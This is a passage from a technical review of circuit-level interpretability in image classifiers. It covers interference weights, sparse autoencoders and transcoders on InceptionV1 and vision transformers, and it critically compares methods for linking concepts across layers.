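fur   = (-0.50,  0.87)
leaf  = (-0.50, -0.87)
```

The dot product measures how much two directions overlap, and is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For wheel and fur, it is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, and the other two pairs also have a dot product of −0.5. Directions at right angles would have a dot product of 0, but with two neurons, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other.

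When a wheel is present, the two neurons have activations of 1 and 0. The next layer can recover each feature by taking the dot product of these activations with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU:

| Present | Wheel, fur, leaf before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheel and fur | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

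A feature active on its own comes through perfectly, two active together come through at half strength, and three cancel out. Small networks trained to compress features in this way learn such arrangements. According to the summary in *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the features in the original 2022 experiments formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and superposition appeared as the features became rarer.

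Now consider the weights from each feature to its recovered copy:

```
             from wheel   from fur   from leaf
to wheel        1.0         -0.5       -0.5
to fur         -0.5          1.0       -0.5
to leaf        -0.5         -0.5        1.0
```

The network only needs to pass each feature on, so the three weights of 1.0 are the real links. The other six weights are by-products of the overlap. A reader could easily invent an explanation for them, for example that fur inhibits wheels because animals don't have wheels.

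When two neurons represent five features, with directions spaced 72 degrees apart, some of the false links become positive. Each feature has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two, so a false link can excite or inhibit and may be nearly as strong as a real one.

In a convolutional network, false links can also have a convincing shape. Suppose that a car neuron looks for wheels at the bottom of its kernel, and that the wheel direction in the layer below overlaps with a cat-leg direction by 0.31. The kernel from cat legs to the car neuron is then the wheel kernel multiplied by 0.31:

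```
from wheels        from cat legs
0   0   0          0     0   0
0   0   0          0     0   0
1   0   1          0.31  0   0.31
```

The false link also has weights at the bottom of the kernel, where legs would be. A sensible spatial pattern is therefore good evidence that the neuron responds to something in that arrangement, but weaker evidence about which of several overlapping features it responds to.

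### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, examine these false links, which they call interference weights. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims. Their central point is that even a perfect list of features comes with false links if the features in two layers overlap, because the weights between them must then overlap as well.

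Interference weights are real in the sense that they affect what the network computes. They also do no good, and the network would perform as well or better without them. The note gives two ways to make this precise, which can disagree:

- *Compare with an ideal network.* The interference is the difference between the observed weights and those that the network would learn if every feature had its own neuron.
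- *Remove the weight.* If setting a weight to zero doesn't increase the error, the weight is interference.

Both are expensive, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

The note's first toy model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained it twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of true links, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would remove some real links and keep some false ones.

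Comparing independent runs is a promising test for interference, although in a real classifier one would first have to match features between runs. Within a single network, the rotating weights of InceptionV1's curve detectors can be used in a similar way, because interference is unlikely to produce the whole set. The dog-head circuit has only a left and a right version to compare, and the car neuron has no second copy.

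In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference in a one-layer network trained on real data to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output makes "utions" more likely, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other large weights were useful, including those from a feature for Chinese text to the characters it predicts. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size was a poor guide to whether a weight was useful.

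Neither study tested a convolutional classifier. The same arithmetic of overlapping directions applies to these networks, so there is probably some interference wherever features share neurons, but these results don't show how much occurs in InceptionV1.

### Unfolding InceptionV1

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might resolve polysemantic neurons by "unfolding" a network, so that each feature gets a unit of its own. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to do this. Given the activations h of all the neurons in a layer at one position, the autoencoder computes

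```
z     = max(0, E·h + b)            feature activations, mostly zero
h'    = D·z + c                    reconstruction of h
error = |h - h'|² + λ · Σ z_i
```

where E and D are learned grids of weights, b and c are learned constants, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training lowers the error, so it rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features. The number λ sets how strongly it penalizes activity. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

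The penalty is necessary because a layer's activations alone don't determine the features. In the example with two neurons, activations of (1, 0) can come from one unit of wheel, or from 1.5 units of wheel, 0.5 of fur and 0.5 of leaf, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The total activity is 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first. This choice is correct only if the network uses few features at a time.

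Gorton trained such autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce little activation. To judge what a feature detects, Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of its activation range, which avoids the main weakness of labels based only on the strongest activations.

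The autoencoders found the missing curve features and also helped with neurons that nobody had been able to classify. They split one second-layer neuron, which the earlier inventory had left without a family, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. They also split a fifth-layer neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same angle. The second case is less clear, because a boundary detector that prefers fur might reasonably count as one feature.

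The results for the neuron that responds to curves at two orientations depend on the settings. If a single-curve feature and the leftover double-curve feature are both active for one curve, a stronger penalty favours using only the single-curve feature, which would explain why the leftover shrank as Gorton raised the penalty λ. But identifying the better setting relied on the expectation that curves are separate features, and there would be no such guide for a less familiar neuron. Gorton presents all of these results as seemingly representative examples and doesn't systematically defend the general trend.

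Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches of the fourth and fifth layers, assuming that each feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable kernel size. Training on all branches of the fifth layer together showed that many features are spread across several branches. Preliminary results for mixed4e were similar, while in mixed5b, near the end of the network, most features were more widely distributed and only a small fraction were concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch. An autoencoder trained on one branch therefore misses features that are visible only across branches.

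*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, by Matthew Bozoukov, continued this work in the middle of the network, from mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders cover whole layers, with 16 times as many features as neurons and at most 32 active at a time. The features concentrated in the 5 by 5 branches respond to complex geometric shapes in mixed4a and to animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b. Mixed4c has both pose features and general animal features, and mixed4d and mixed4e have features for particular species. This fits the ordering claim, though Bozoukov chose examples rather than classifying every feature.

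The same study describes a circuit between features in three successive layers. Features for animals facing left and animals facing right in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. That feature leads to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit, in which two directions merge. The second step doesn't fit the composition claim, because a face is not part of a leg. The face feature may supply context, since an animal's legs are probably near its face, or the link may be partly interference.

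Bozoukov mentions two ways to find such links. One is to multiply the weights between the layers by the feature directions. The other is to find the position whose activations best match a first-layer feature, remove those activations, see where the next layer changes most, and choose the feature there with the most similar direction. This removes all of the first layer's activations at that position, so the change may not come from the first-layer feature. The method also always picks a next-layer feature, even when none is very similar. According to Bozoukov, Gorton has separately found a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b.

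Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, later extended the method to the final stage of a ConvNeXt trained to classify aircraft. Autoencoder features remain difficult to name, for much the same reasons as neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that selecting images above an activation threshold can be misleading because a slightly different threshold may select quite different images.

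### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

If a layer has one true set of features, retraining an autoencoder on that layer should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this in language models by changing only the random starting weights. They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and counted a feature as shared if its match in the other run scored at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

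Paulo and Belrose also trained nine autoencoders on the small model. About 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Shared features were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had accurate explanations. A feature's interpretability is therefore weak evidence that it would appear in another run.

In language models, autoencoders that penalize total activity, like Gorton's, were more consistent than TopK autoencoders, like Bozoukov's. This is some reason to trust the curve features more than the animal circuit, though the result may not hold for InceptionV1.

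Autoencoders trained on vision models also learn different features from one run to the next. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders four times on each of several vision models, including ConvNeXt. They matched the features of each pair of runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, the average was 0.54 for TopK autoencoders and 0.71 for ordinary ones. As a first approximation, they interpret a score of about 0.5 as half the concepts reappearing and half being new. A score of 0.54 could equally come from every feature's direction shifting by about 57 degrees.

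To fix this, they require each feature direction to be a weighted average of activations the network actually produces, with a small allowance for deviation. The average similarity rose to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Part of this agreement follows from the constraint, because each run builds its directions from averages of the same data. The agreement shows that the features are reproducible, but not that the network uses them.

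Fel, Lubana and colleagues partly tested whether networks use the features their method finds. The final layer of a classifier has a known weight vector for each class, so they measured how closely the best-matching feature aligned with it. With 32,000 features, the relaxed version of their method scored 0.56 on ConvNeXt and 0.62 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 for TopK. However, a class's weight vector may be a sum of several features, as the composition claim suggests. An equal mixture of ten unrelated features has a similarity of only 0.32 with each of them, so the test favours features for whole classes over features for parts.

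They also made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object activated a feature of its own. On a ResNet, TopK was right 82% of the time and their unrelaxed version 96%. TopK's score is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time with 20 objects, though only 56% with nine.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a language model, and estimated that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio to allow for unstable features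 being active less often.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of the layer's activation space in each run, so they were not random. Different runs seem to divide this region differently.

For links, even this kind of instability matters. Suppose that one run finds features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds them along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs cover the same plane. A later neuron with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 on the two underlying neurons has these links:

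| Run | Link from first feature | Link from second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |

The neuron appears to combine two features in the first run and copy one in the second, even though the network is the same. The directions in this example are 45 degrees apart, which just passes the 0.7 threshold for a match, so even features that count as shared can have different links. Most stable features probably match much more closely.

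*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### How the size of the autoencoder changes the features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether larger autoencoders converge on a complete list of basic features. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2, then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction because they held information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar existing features that held the same information.

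Some features in the larger autoencoders combined several from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The penalty on activity favours the second solution even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

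To check whether an autoencoder's features combine simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein separated into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The researchers recommend choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task, and are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

This complicates the composition claim. Suppose a layer represents eyes and snouts separately, and they usually occur together. A large enough autoencoder may then learn an "eye and snout" feature for that layer, which looks like the dog's face that the standard account predicts, but the autoencoder would have combined the two. Showing that the network combines them would require evidence that a later neuron responds to eyes and a snout together differently from the sum of its responses to each.

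### From features back to links

Replacing neurons with features gives better-defined things to link, but the links still have to be found. In principle, the kernel between two features follows from the network's weights:

```
link_ij(d) = e_j · W(d) · d_i
```

Here d_i is the direction of upstream feature i, W(d) holds the weights between the two layers' neurons at relative position d, and e_j is the row for feature j in the downstream autoencoder's matrix E. As with effective weights, this formula ignores any ReLU between the two features.

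The fourth and fifth layers of InceptionV1 have 256 and 480 neurons, which makes 122,880 pairs of neurons between the layers. With eight times as many features as neurons in both layers, there are about 7.9 million pairs of features. The weights between features also contain interference, because the features still share the original neurons.

The reconstruction also leaves out part of each layer's activations. In tests on DINOv2 by Fel, Lubana and colleagues, TopK features accounted for about 90% of the variance in the activations and ordinary ones for 84%. The rest still reaches the next layer, so links between features can't account for everything a later neuron receives. The missing part may matter more or less than its size suggests, since a small change in activations can have a large effect on a class score.

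Turner and colleagues attempted the complete expansion for their one-layer language model, using a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The model's 2.9 million original weights became about 331 million weights between interpretable units. They then removed weights, starting with those that affected the output least. Removing 70% raised the error on unseen text by only about 0.01, compared with an error of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 99% left about as many weights as the original model had, but made performance much worse.

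In a random sample of the expanded weights, nearly half helped the model on average, although many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues therefore say that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading circuits from the weights, and they suspect that a sparser description would require different features.

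## Links measured from data: graphs of concepts across layers

A trained network's weights are the same for every image, but the effect of one neuron on another changes from image to image. Researchers therefore also define links by running images through the network and measuring how much an upstream neuron or concept influences a downstream one, or how closely the two vary together. From here on, *link* means this measured influence or association rather than a weight.

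The simplest measure of influence is *attribution*, which multiplies the upstream activation by the gradient of the downstream activation with respect to it. If neuron B reads neuron A directly, the gradient is the weight when B is active and 0 when B's ReLU is off. Here are three made-up images with a weight of 0.5:

| Image | A | B's bias and other inputs | B's output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
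| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 2.0 × 0 = 0 |

On the second image, A contributes nothing. On the third, B's other inputs keep B off, and the attribution is 0 for any value of A that leaves B off. The average over the three images is 0.33, which isn't the attribution on any of them. A measured link therefore describes either a single image or an average that hides this variation.

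Attribution also misses inhibition strong enough to keep a neuron's output at 0. Suppose the weight from A to B is −0.5, A is 2.0, and B's bias and other inputs come to 0.8. B's sum is −0.2, so B outputs 0 and the attribution is 0. If A were switched off, B would output 0.8. Switching A off and measuring the change in B detects the inhibition, but this takes a separate run for every upstream neuron, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

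### Early graphs and hierarchies

Explanatory graphs, which Quanshi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, link patterns instead of whole neurons. The method separates the object parts that a neuron responds to and makes each a node. It then links nodes in different layers that tend to be active together at consistent relative positions. These links are associations, so they don't show that one pattern causes another. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) object in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* that earlier work on turning convolutional networks into graphs covered only objects and their parts, leaving out textures and colours, and gave the links no meaningful weights.

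In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) studied a different kind of hierarchy, made up of categories such as "husky", "canine", "mammal" and "animal" from WordNet, a database of how words relate in meaning. For each category, they found the regions of a layer that mattered most to it and trained a linear classifier to recognise those regions. They scored each neuron by how much adding it to random groups of other neurons improved the classifier on average.

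In VGG-19, one neuron in a late layer was among the most important for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the training labels named only specific classes. The "bird" classifier also responded to car wheels, because birds and cars shared some important neurons. But a husky is a kind of animal, not a part of one, so this hierarchy differs from the one in the composition claim. The scores also connect neurons to categories within a layer, not to neurons in other layers.

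### Linking clusters of image regions

Kowal and colleagues' Visual Concept Connectome is a graph for one class, such as "tow truck", whose nodes are concepts at several layers. No one supplies a list of concepts in advance. The method finds them by clustering, as follows:

1. Choose the layers to study and run 50 images of the class through the network.
2. At the last chosen layer, divide each image into regions with similar activations. Divide each region further using the activations of the previous chosen layer, and continue down to the first.
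3. Cut out each region, replace everything outside it with zeros, enlarge it to the size of a full image and run it through the network.
4. At each layer, average each region's activations over all positions and sort the regions into 25 clusters. Discard the small clusters. Each remaining cluster is a concept, represented by its centre.
5. For each upstream concept, train a linear classifier to tell its regions from random images. This gives a direction that points towards the concept, called a concept activation vector.
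6. For each region in a downstream concept, check whether a small step in the upstream direction would bring the downstream activations closer to the downstream concept's centre.

The weight of the link is the fraction of regions for which it would:

```
            regions of B that move closer to B's centre
A → B   =   ───────────────────────────────────────────
                        all regions of B
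```

The weight is the fraction of regions that move closer, so if 40 of 50 do, the weight is 0.8. This extends TCAV, an earlier method that measured a concept's effect on a class score, to pairs of concepts at any two layers. Kowal and colleagues repeat the measurement with 20 sets of random images and keep only links whose weights differ significantly from the chance level of 0.5. The weight doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a concept that moves every region slightly closer has a weight of 1. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign to its explanation, and would count the regions that move further away.

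In a graph of VGG-16 for "tow truck", a mid-level concept that Kowal and colleagues describe as "wheel on the road" has links from wheels and asphalt. In a graph of GoogLeNet for "jay", two late bird concepts, one for blue jays and one for other kinds, have links from bird parts but also from tree branches and background. The last layer's concepts for tow trucks include the truck and its surroundings, and both strongly affect the class score. Some of these links resemble the composition claim, but the links from branches and background to bird concepts do not, because branches and background are not parts of a bird.

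Kowal and colleagues also measured the shape of graphs that included every layer of VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer. The branching factor, a measure of how many links each concept has, ranged from 5 to 15 and fell to about 2 near the end of the network. The number of concepts peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through, and also fell to about 2. The researchers interpret the last two concepts as the object and its background. The averages cover only ten classes, probably because a graph of all layers takes about 36 hours to compute, compared with 15 minutes for four layers.

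The procedure explains some of these findings. A concept can't have more links than there are concepts to link it to, so the branching factor must fall when only two concepts remain. Earlier regions are subdivisions of later ones, so they can only be smaller. In a ResNet-50, the average region grew from 4% of the image in the first of four layers to 48% in the last. Kowal and colleagues present this growth as a check that the regions follow the receptive fields, but acknowledge that the design leads to it.

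If the method has cut a region containing a wheel and a road into a wheel and a piece of road, the earlier concepts will look like parts of the later one whether or not the network combines them. The evidence for composition therefore has to come from the weights of the links. In the four-layer graphs of ResNet-50, these averaged 0.41, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.92 from first to last, with the last average covering the links to the class score. Only that average is far from the chance level of 0.5, although averaging can hide links with weights far above and far below 0.5.

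The weights also depend on which layers the graph includes. Average weights tended to rise towards the last layers in the four-layer graphs, but fell in the later layers when the graph included all of VGG-16's layers. One reason may be that each layer's regions subdivide those in the next layer included in the graph, so adding a layer changes the concepts below it.

The graphs can still help locate a mistake. A ResNet-50 classified a tricycle with a collapsible hood as a rickshaw. Kowal and colleagues compared the image's regions with the concepts in the graphs for both classes. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the hood and background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. This suggests where the error began, though the match alone doesn't show that the hood caused it.

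### Silencing a neuron and comparing its images

A connectome's concepts are directions, so a link between them doesn't identify which neurons are involved. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) links individual neurons and starts from a single image instead of a class. The method first selects the neurons for which the image is in the top 1% of all images by activation. It then uses two scores to build a circuit forwards through the network from each of these neurons.

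The *neuron sensitivity score* measures influence. Kwon and colleagues set an upstream neuron to zero and record how much each neuron in the next layer drops. They count increases as zero and divide each drop by the total. Here is a made-up case:

| Downstream neuron | Before | After | Drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5, counted as 0 | 0 |

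The upstream neuron inhibits D, but the score doesn't record this. Dividing by the total also means that B and C would keep their scores if their drops were 0.018 and 0.002. The score ranks the targets of one upstream neuron but doesn't show whether the neuron's effect on any of them is large.

The *semantic flow score* measures whether two neurons respond to similar images. It is the fraction of the upstream neuron's most activating images that are also among the downstream neuron's. If the neurons share four of their top ten images, the score is 0.4. Kwon and colleagues keep a link only if the sensitivity score is unusually high and the semantic flow score is above the layer's average. They then repeat the process from each newly linked neuron until no more links pass both tests.

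One image usually produces several circuits. Kwon and colleagues found 17 in a ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. A peacock circuit in the same network goes from broad blue tones to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. Circuits from different classes can share a concept, such as "wheel" for tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

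The peacock circuit shows a feature becoming more specific with depth, which fits the ordering claim. It doesn't show different parts forming a whole, and the method is poorly suited to finding that. An eye neuron's strongest images may be close-ups of eyes, while a face neuron's may be whole faces. Even if the face neuron depends on the eye neuron, they may share few top images, and the semantic flow score would then remove the link. Kwon and colleagues show pairs of neurons in which silencing one strongly affects the other but the two share few top images. They treat such links as probably spurious, but some may connect a part to a whole.

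Other evidence supports the choice of neurons more than the choice of links. Switching off all the neurons in an image's circuits lowered the class score much more than switching off the same number of neurons elsewhere. In a study with 33 participants, over 90% found the links appropriate, and 70% preferred the circuits to a Visual Concept Connectome for showing meaningful and varied concepts. But participants could judge only whether two sets of pictures seemed related, and the semantic flow score had already selected neurons with similar pictures.

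Kwon and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues, which scores connections by activation times gradient and produces one circuit for a small set of images. When Kwon and colleagues removed connections in order of score in the last block of a ResNet-50, performance fell slightly faster with the gradient scores, so measuring the effect of removing each neuron was no better at identifying important connections in this comparison. However, the method of Kwon and colleagues does separate the circuits for different concepts.

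### Correlating scores for named concepts

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) used a fixed list of concepts and measured how the concepts' scores varied together across layers. They labelled handwritten digits with 21 concepts at three levels: strokes, local shapes such as corners, and the digits themselves. For photographs of ten kinds of animal, they used 49 concepts at four levels, from colours and textures to the animal's identity. They trained a three-layer network to tell even digits from odd ones, and a five-layer network to tell carnivores from herbivores.

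Each network has an added attention module that scores how relevant each concept is to an image. To get concept scores for one neuron, Mu and colleagues make a picture of the pattern the neuron has learned, overlay it on each of many input images, and run the results through the network and the module. For two neurons in neighbouring layers, they then calculate Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the upstream neuron's score for concept i and the downstream neuron's score for concept j. The correlation is 1 if the two scores rank the images in the same order and −1 if in opposite orders.

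The *concept transition matrix* contains the absolute values of these correlations, scaled so that each row adds up to 1:

```
T_ij = |ρ_ij| / Σ_t |ρ_it|
```

The formula leaves out a small constant that avoids division by zero. Suppose an upstream "vertical stroke" score has correlations of 0.30 with "cornered shape", −0.15 with "open shape" and 0.05 with "digit 7". The matrix row is then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The negative correlation becomes a positive link, and correlations a tenth as large would give the same row.

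For images of a seven, typical matrices contained a path from vertical strokes and curves to cornered shapes, and then to the digit. For seals, the path went from colour and fur to body parts such as tails and claws, then to physical traits and habits, and finally to "seal". In both networks, links to higher-level concepts grew stronger with depth. These paths closely match the standard account, but the method would probably produce similar ones even if the neurons were not connected.

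Both neurons' concept scores come from the same photographs, processed by the same full network and attention module, and not from the neurons' activations. Only the overlay differs. A photograph of a seven is likely to score highly for "cornered shape" with one overlay and for "digit 7" with the other. Across many images, these scores will correlate because sevens have corners. The measured link therefore reflects, at least partly, how the concepts occur together in the data rather than how one layer computes them from another.

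A correlation also has no direction. Mu and colleagues call a link "forward" if the downstream concept is at a higher level in their list and "backward" if it is at a lower one. For the digits, pairs of neurons with links both ways were more common than pairs with only forward links. Mu and colleagues suggest that low-level and high-level concepts help refine each other. But the network passes information only from earlier layers to later ones, and two concepts that occur together would also produce links both ways.

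Mu and colleagues tested whether the connections mattered by setting the weights between linked neurons to zero. In the digit network, accuracy fell to about chance after they removed close to 30% of the weights, while removing nearly 95% of the weights between unlinked neurons left it at around 60%. This suggests the method finds important pairs of neurons, but it doesn't show that the concept names describe what passes between them. The results for animals were less clear, because removing the weights between linked neurons did not produce the fastest drop in accuracy.

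### Replacing a layer with a sparse substitute

The methods so far measure links through the original network, where a feature's effect passes through many neurons that each carry several features. A *transcoder* replaces part of the network with something easier to trace. It imitates a layer's computation by reconstructing the layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations. Both use only a few active features at a time.

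Researchers have mostly used transcoders on transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small fully connected network, the MLP block, processes each token separately. The transcoder takes the place of the MLP block:

```
z       = TopK( E·x + b )          feature activations, mostly zero
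MLP(x)  ≈ D·z + c
```

Here x is the block's input, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Each feature has an encoder vector, its row of E, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, its column of D, which it adds to the output. Skip connections carry that output to later layers, where another feature can read it. Ignoring attention and normalization, the link from feature s to an active later feature t is

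```
link = (activation of s) × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)
```

If feature s has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.8), and feature t has an encoder vector of (1, −0.5), the link from s to t is 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. This is activation times gradient again, but between features instead of neurons. The dot product is the same for every image, so the link varies only with the activation of s and whether t is active.

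In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such links to study how two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. They trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each layer. For each icon, they traced positive links backwards from the score for the abstract word and divided the credit in proportion to link strength. If the score receives 3 from a fire feature and 1 from a face feature, fire gets 75% of the credit and face gets 25%. Each share is then divided among that feature's own inputs.

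In CLIP, colours, shapes and textures received the most credit in every layer, while the share for objects, abstract ideas and text rose gradually with depth. DINOv2 showed broadly the same trend. This supports the weak form of the ordering claim, as Dorszewski and colleagues' results for vision transformers did. But many paths ran through colours and shapes all the way to the abstract word, without an object in between.

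The labels for these features need some caution. Ding and colleagues matched features to words by correlation, but for each icon they allowed only words for things that a language model had listed as visible in it. A feature could therefore get a label that fitted the picture even if it responded to something else. They checked the labels against the judgements of three annotators. Where at least two annotators agreed, 84.6% of the automatic labels had the right type, such as "object" or "text", though this doesn't confirm the specific word.

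Ding and colleagues also tested whether the links made sense by comparing them with deliberately mismatched pairs. Where most annotators agreed, the annotators found a specific relation between the concrete and abstract concepts in 74.6% of real links and 22.9% of mismatched ones. This control is useful because people can find a connection between almost any two ideas. However, the icons are much simpler than photographs. The researchers also averaged activations over all patches, so the links don't record where anything was.

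### Features that write to many layers

A *cross-layer transcoder* lets each feature contribute directly to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two CLIP models. Their links are between whole layers instead of features. If c_ij is what layer i's features contribute to the reconstructed output ŷ_j of layer j, the score is

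```
C_ij = (c_ij · ŷ_j) / |ŷ_j|²
```

Suppose ŷ_j is (4, 0), and two layers contribute (3, 2) and (1, −2). Their scores are 12/16 = 0.75 and 4/16 = 0.25. The scores for a given output add up to 1, and a layer whose contribution opposes the output has a negative score. Chatzoudis and colleagues average the scores over tokens and images.

For tokens that represent image patches, most of each layer's output came from that layer's own features. For the classification token, which gathers information about the whole image, the output came from features spread over many earlier layers. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the network builds its summary of the image gradually.

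How far these scores apply to the original network depends on how well the substitute works. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this by replacing the MLP blocks and measuring accuracy on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes:

| Replaced blocks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.42 |
| All layers, classification token only | 80.86 |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 80.44 |
| All layers, all tokens | 68.90 |

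Ordinary transcoders did slightly better in the last case, at 70.10%. The substitute is therefore least reliable when it processes image patches from the first layer onwards, where edges and textures would have to combine into parts.

A more basic charge against cross-layer transcoders is that they can learn unfaithful circuits, which produce the right output by different steps. Training rewards using few features, and one early feature that writes to several layers can save the cost of new features in those layers. Suppose a network detects a face only when it finds both an eye and a snout. A cross-layer transcoder could skip the face feature and let the eye and snout features each write half of the "face" output directly:

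| Eye | Snout | Face output in the network | Face output by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the training photographs nearly always show both eyes and snouts or neither, the shortcut is almost perfect on them. The graph would then show eyes and snouts contributing separately, because the substitute computes a sum, although the network computes a conjunction that requires both. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't distinguish the sum from the conjunction.

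There is some evidence from language models that early features partly reconstruct the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on a 36-layer language model with a total of 360 active features per token, and let training decide how to divide them between layers. The third layer received 13.8 and the last 0.9, whereas an equal division would have given each layer 10. Zhuo and colleagues explain that earlier features do part of the reconstruction for the last layers, and cite an observation by Lange and colleagues that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. A feature's position in the transcoder may therefore differ from the position of the corresponding step in the network, though this doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong. The same effect could explain why Chatzoudis and colleagues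 found credit spread over early layers.

Both 2026 studies of vision used transformers, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a transcoder on a convolutional classifier. The idea should carry over, but the transcoder would need a kernel for each feature, because a 3 by 3 convolution reads nine positions while an MLP block processes one token at a time. The links between features would then have a spatial pattern, like the arch shape in the kernels of InceptionV1's curve detectors.

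### Where the methods disagree

The methods differ in what they link and in what they leave out:

| Method | What it links | Sign | Relative position | One image or average | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Neurons or features | Yes | Can be kept | One image | Causal for small changes |
| Explanatory graphs | Part patterns | No | Yes | Across images | Correlational |
| Visual Concept Connectome | Clusters of regions | Above or below 0.5 | No | Across one class | Causal for small changes |
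| Granular Concept Circuits | Neurons | Positive only | No | Influence on one image, overlap across images | Causal, with a correlational filter |
| ConceptFlow | Named concepts at pairs of neurons | Removed | No | Across images | Correlational |
| Transcoders (Ding and colleagues) | Sparse features | Positive only | No | One image | Causal within the substitute |
| Cross-layer transcoders (Chatzoudis and colleagues) | Whole layers | Yes | No | Across images | A division of the substitute's output |

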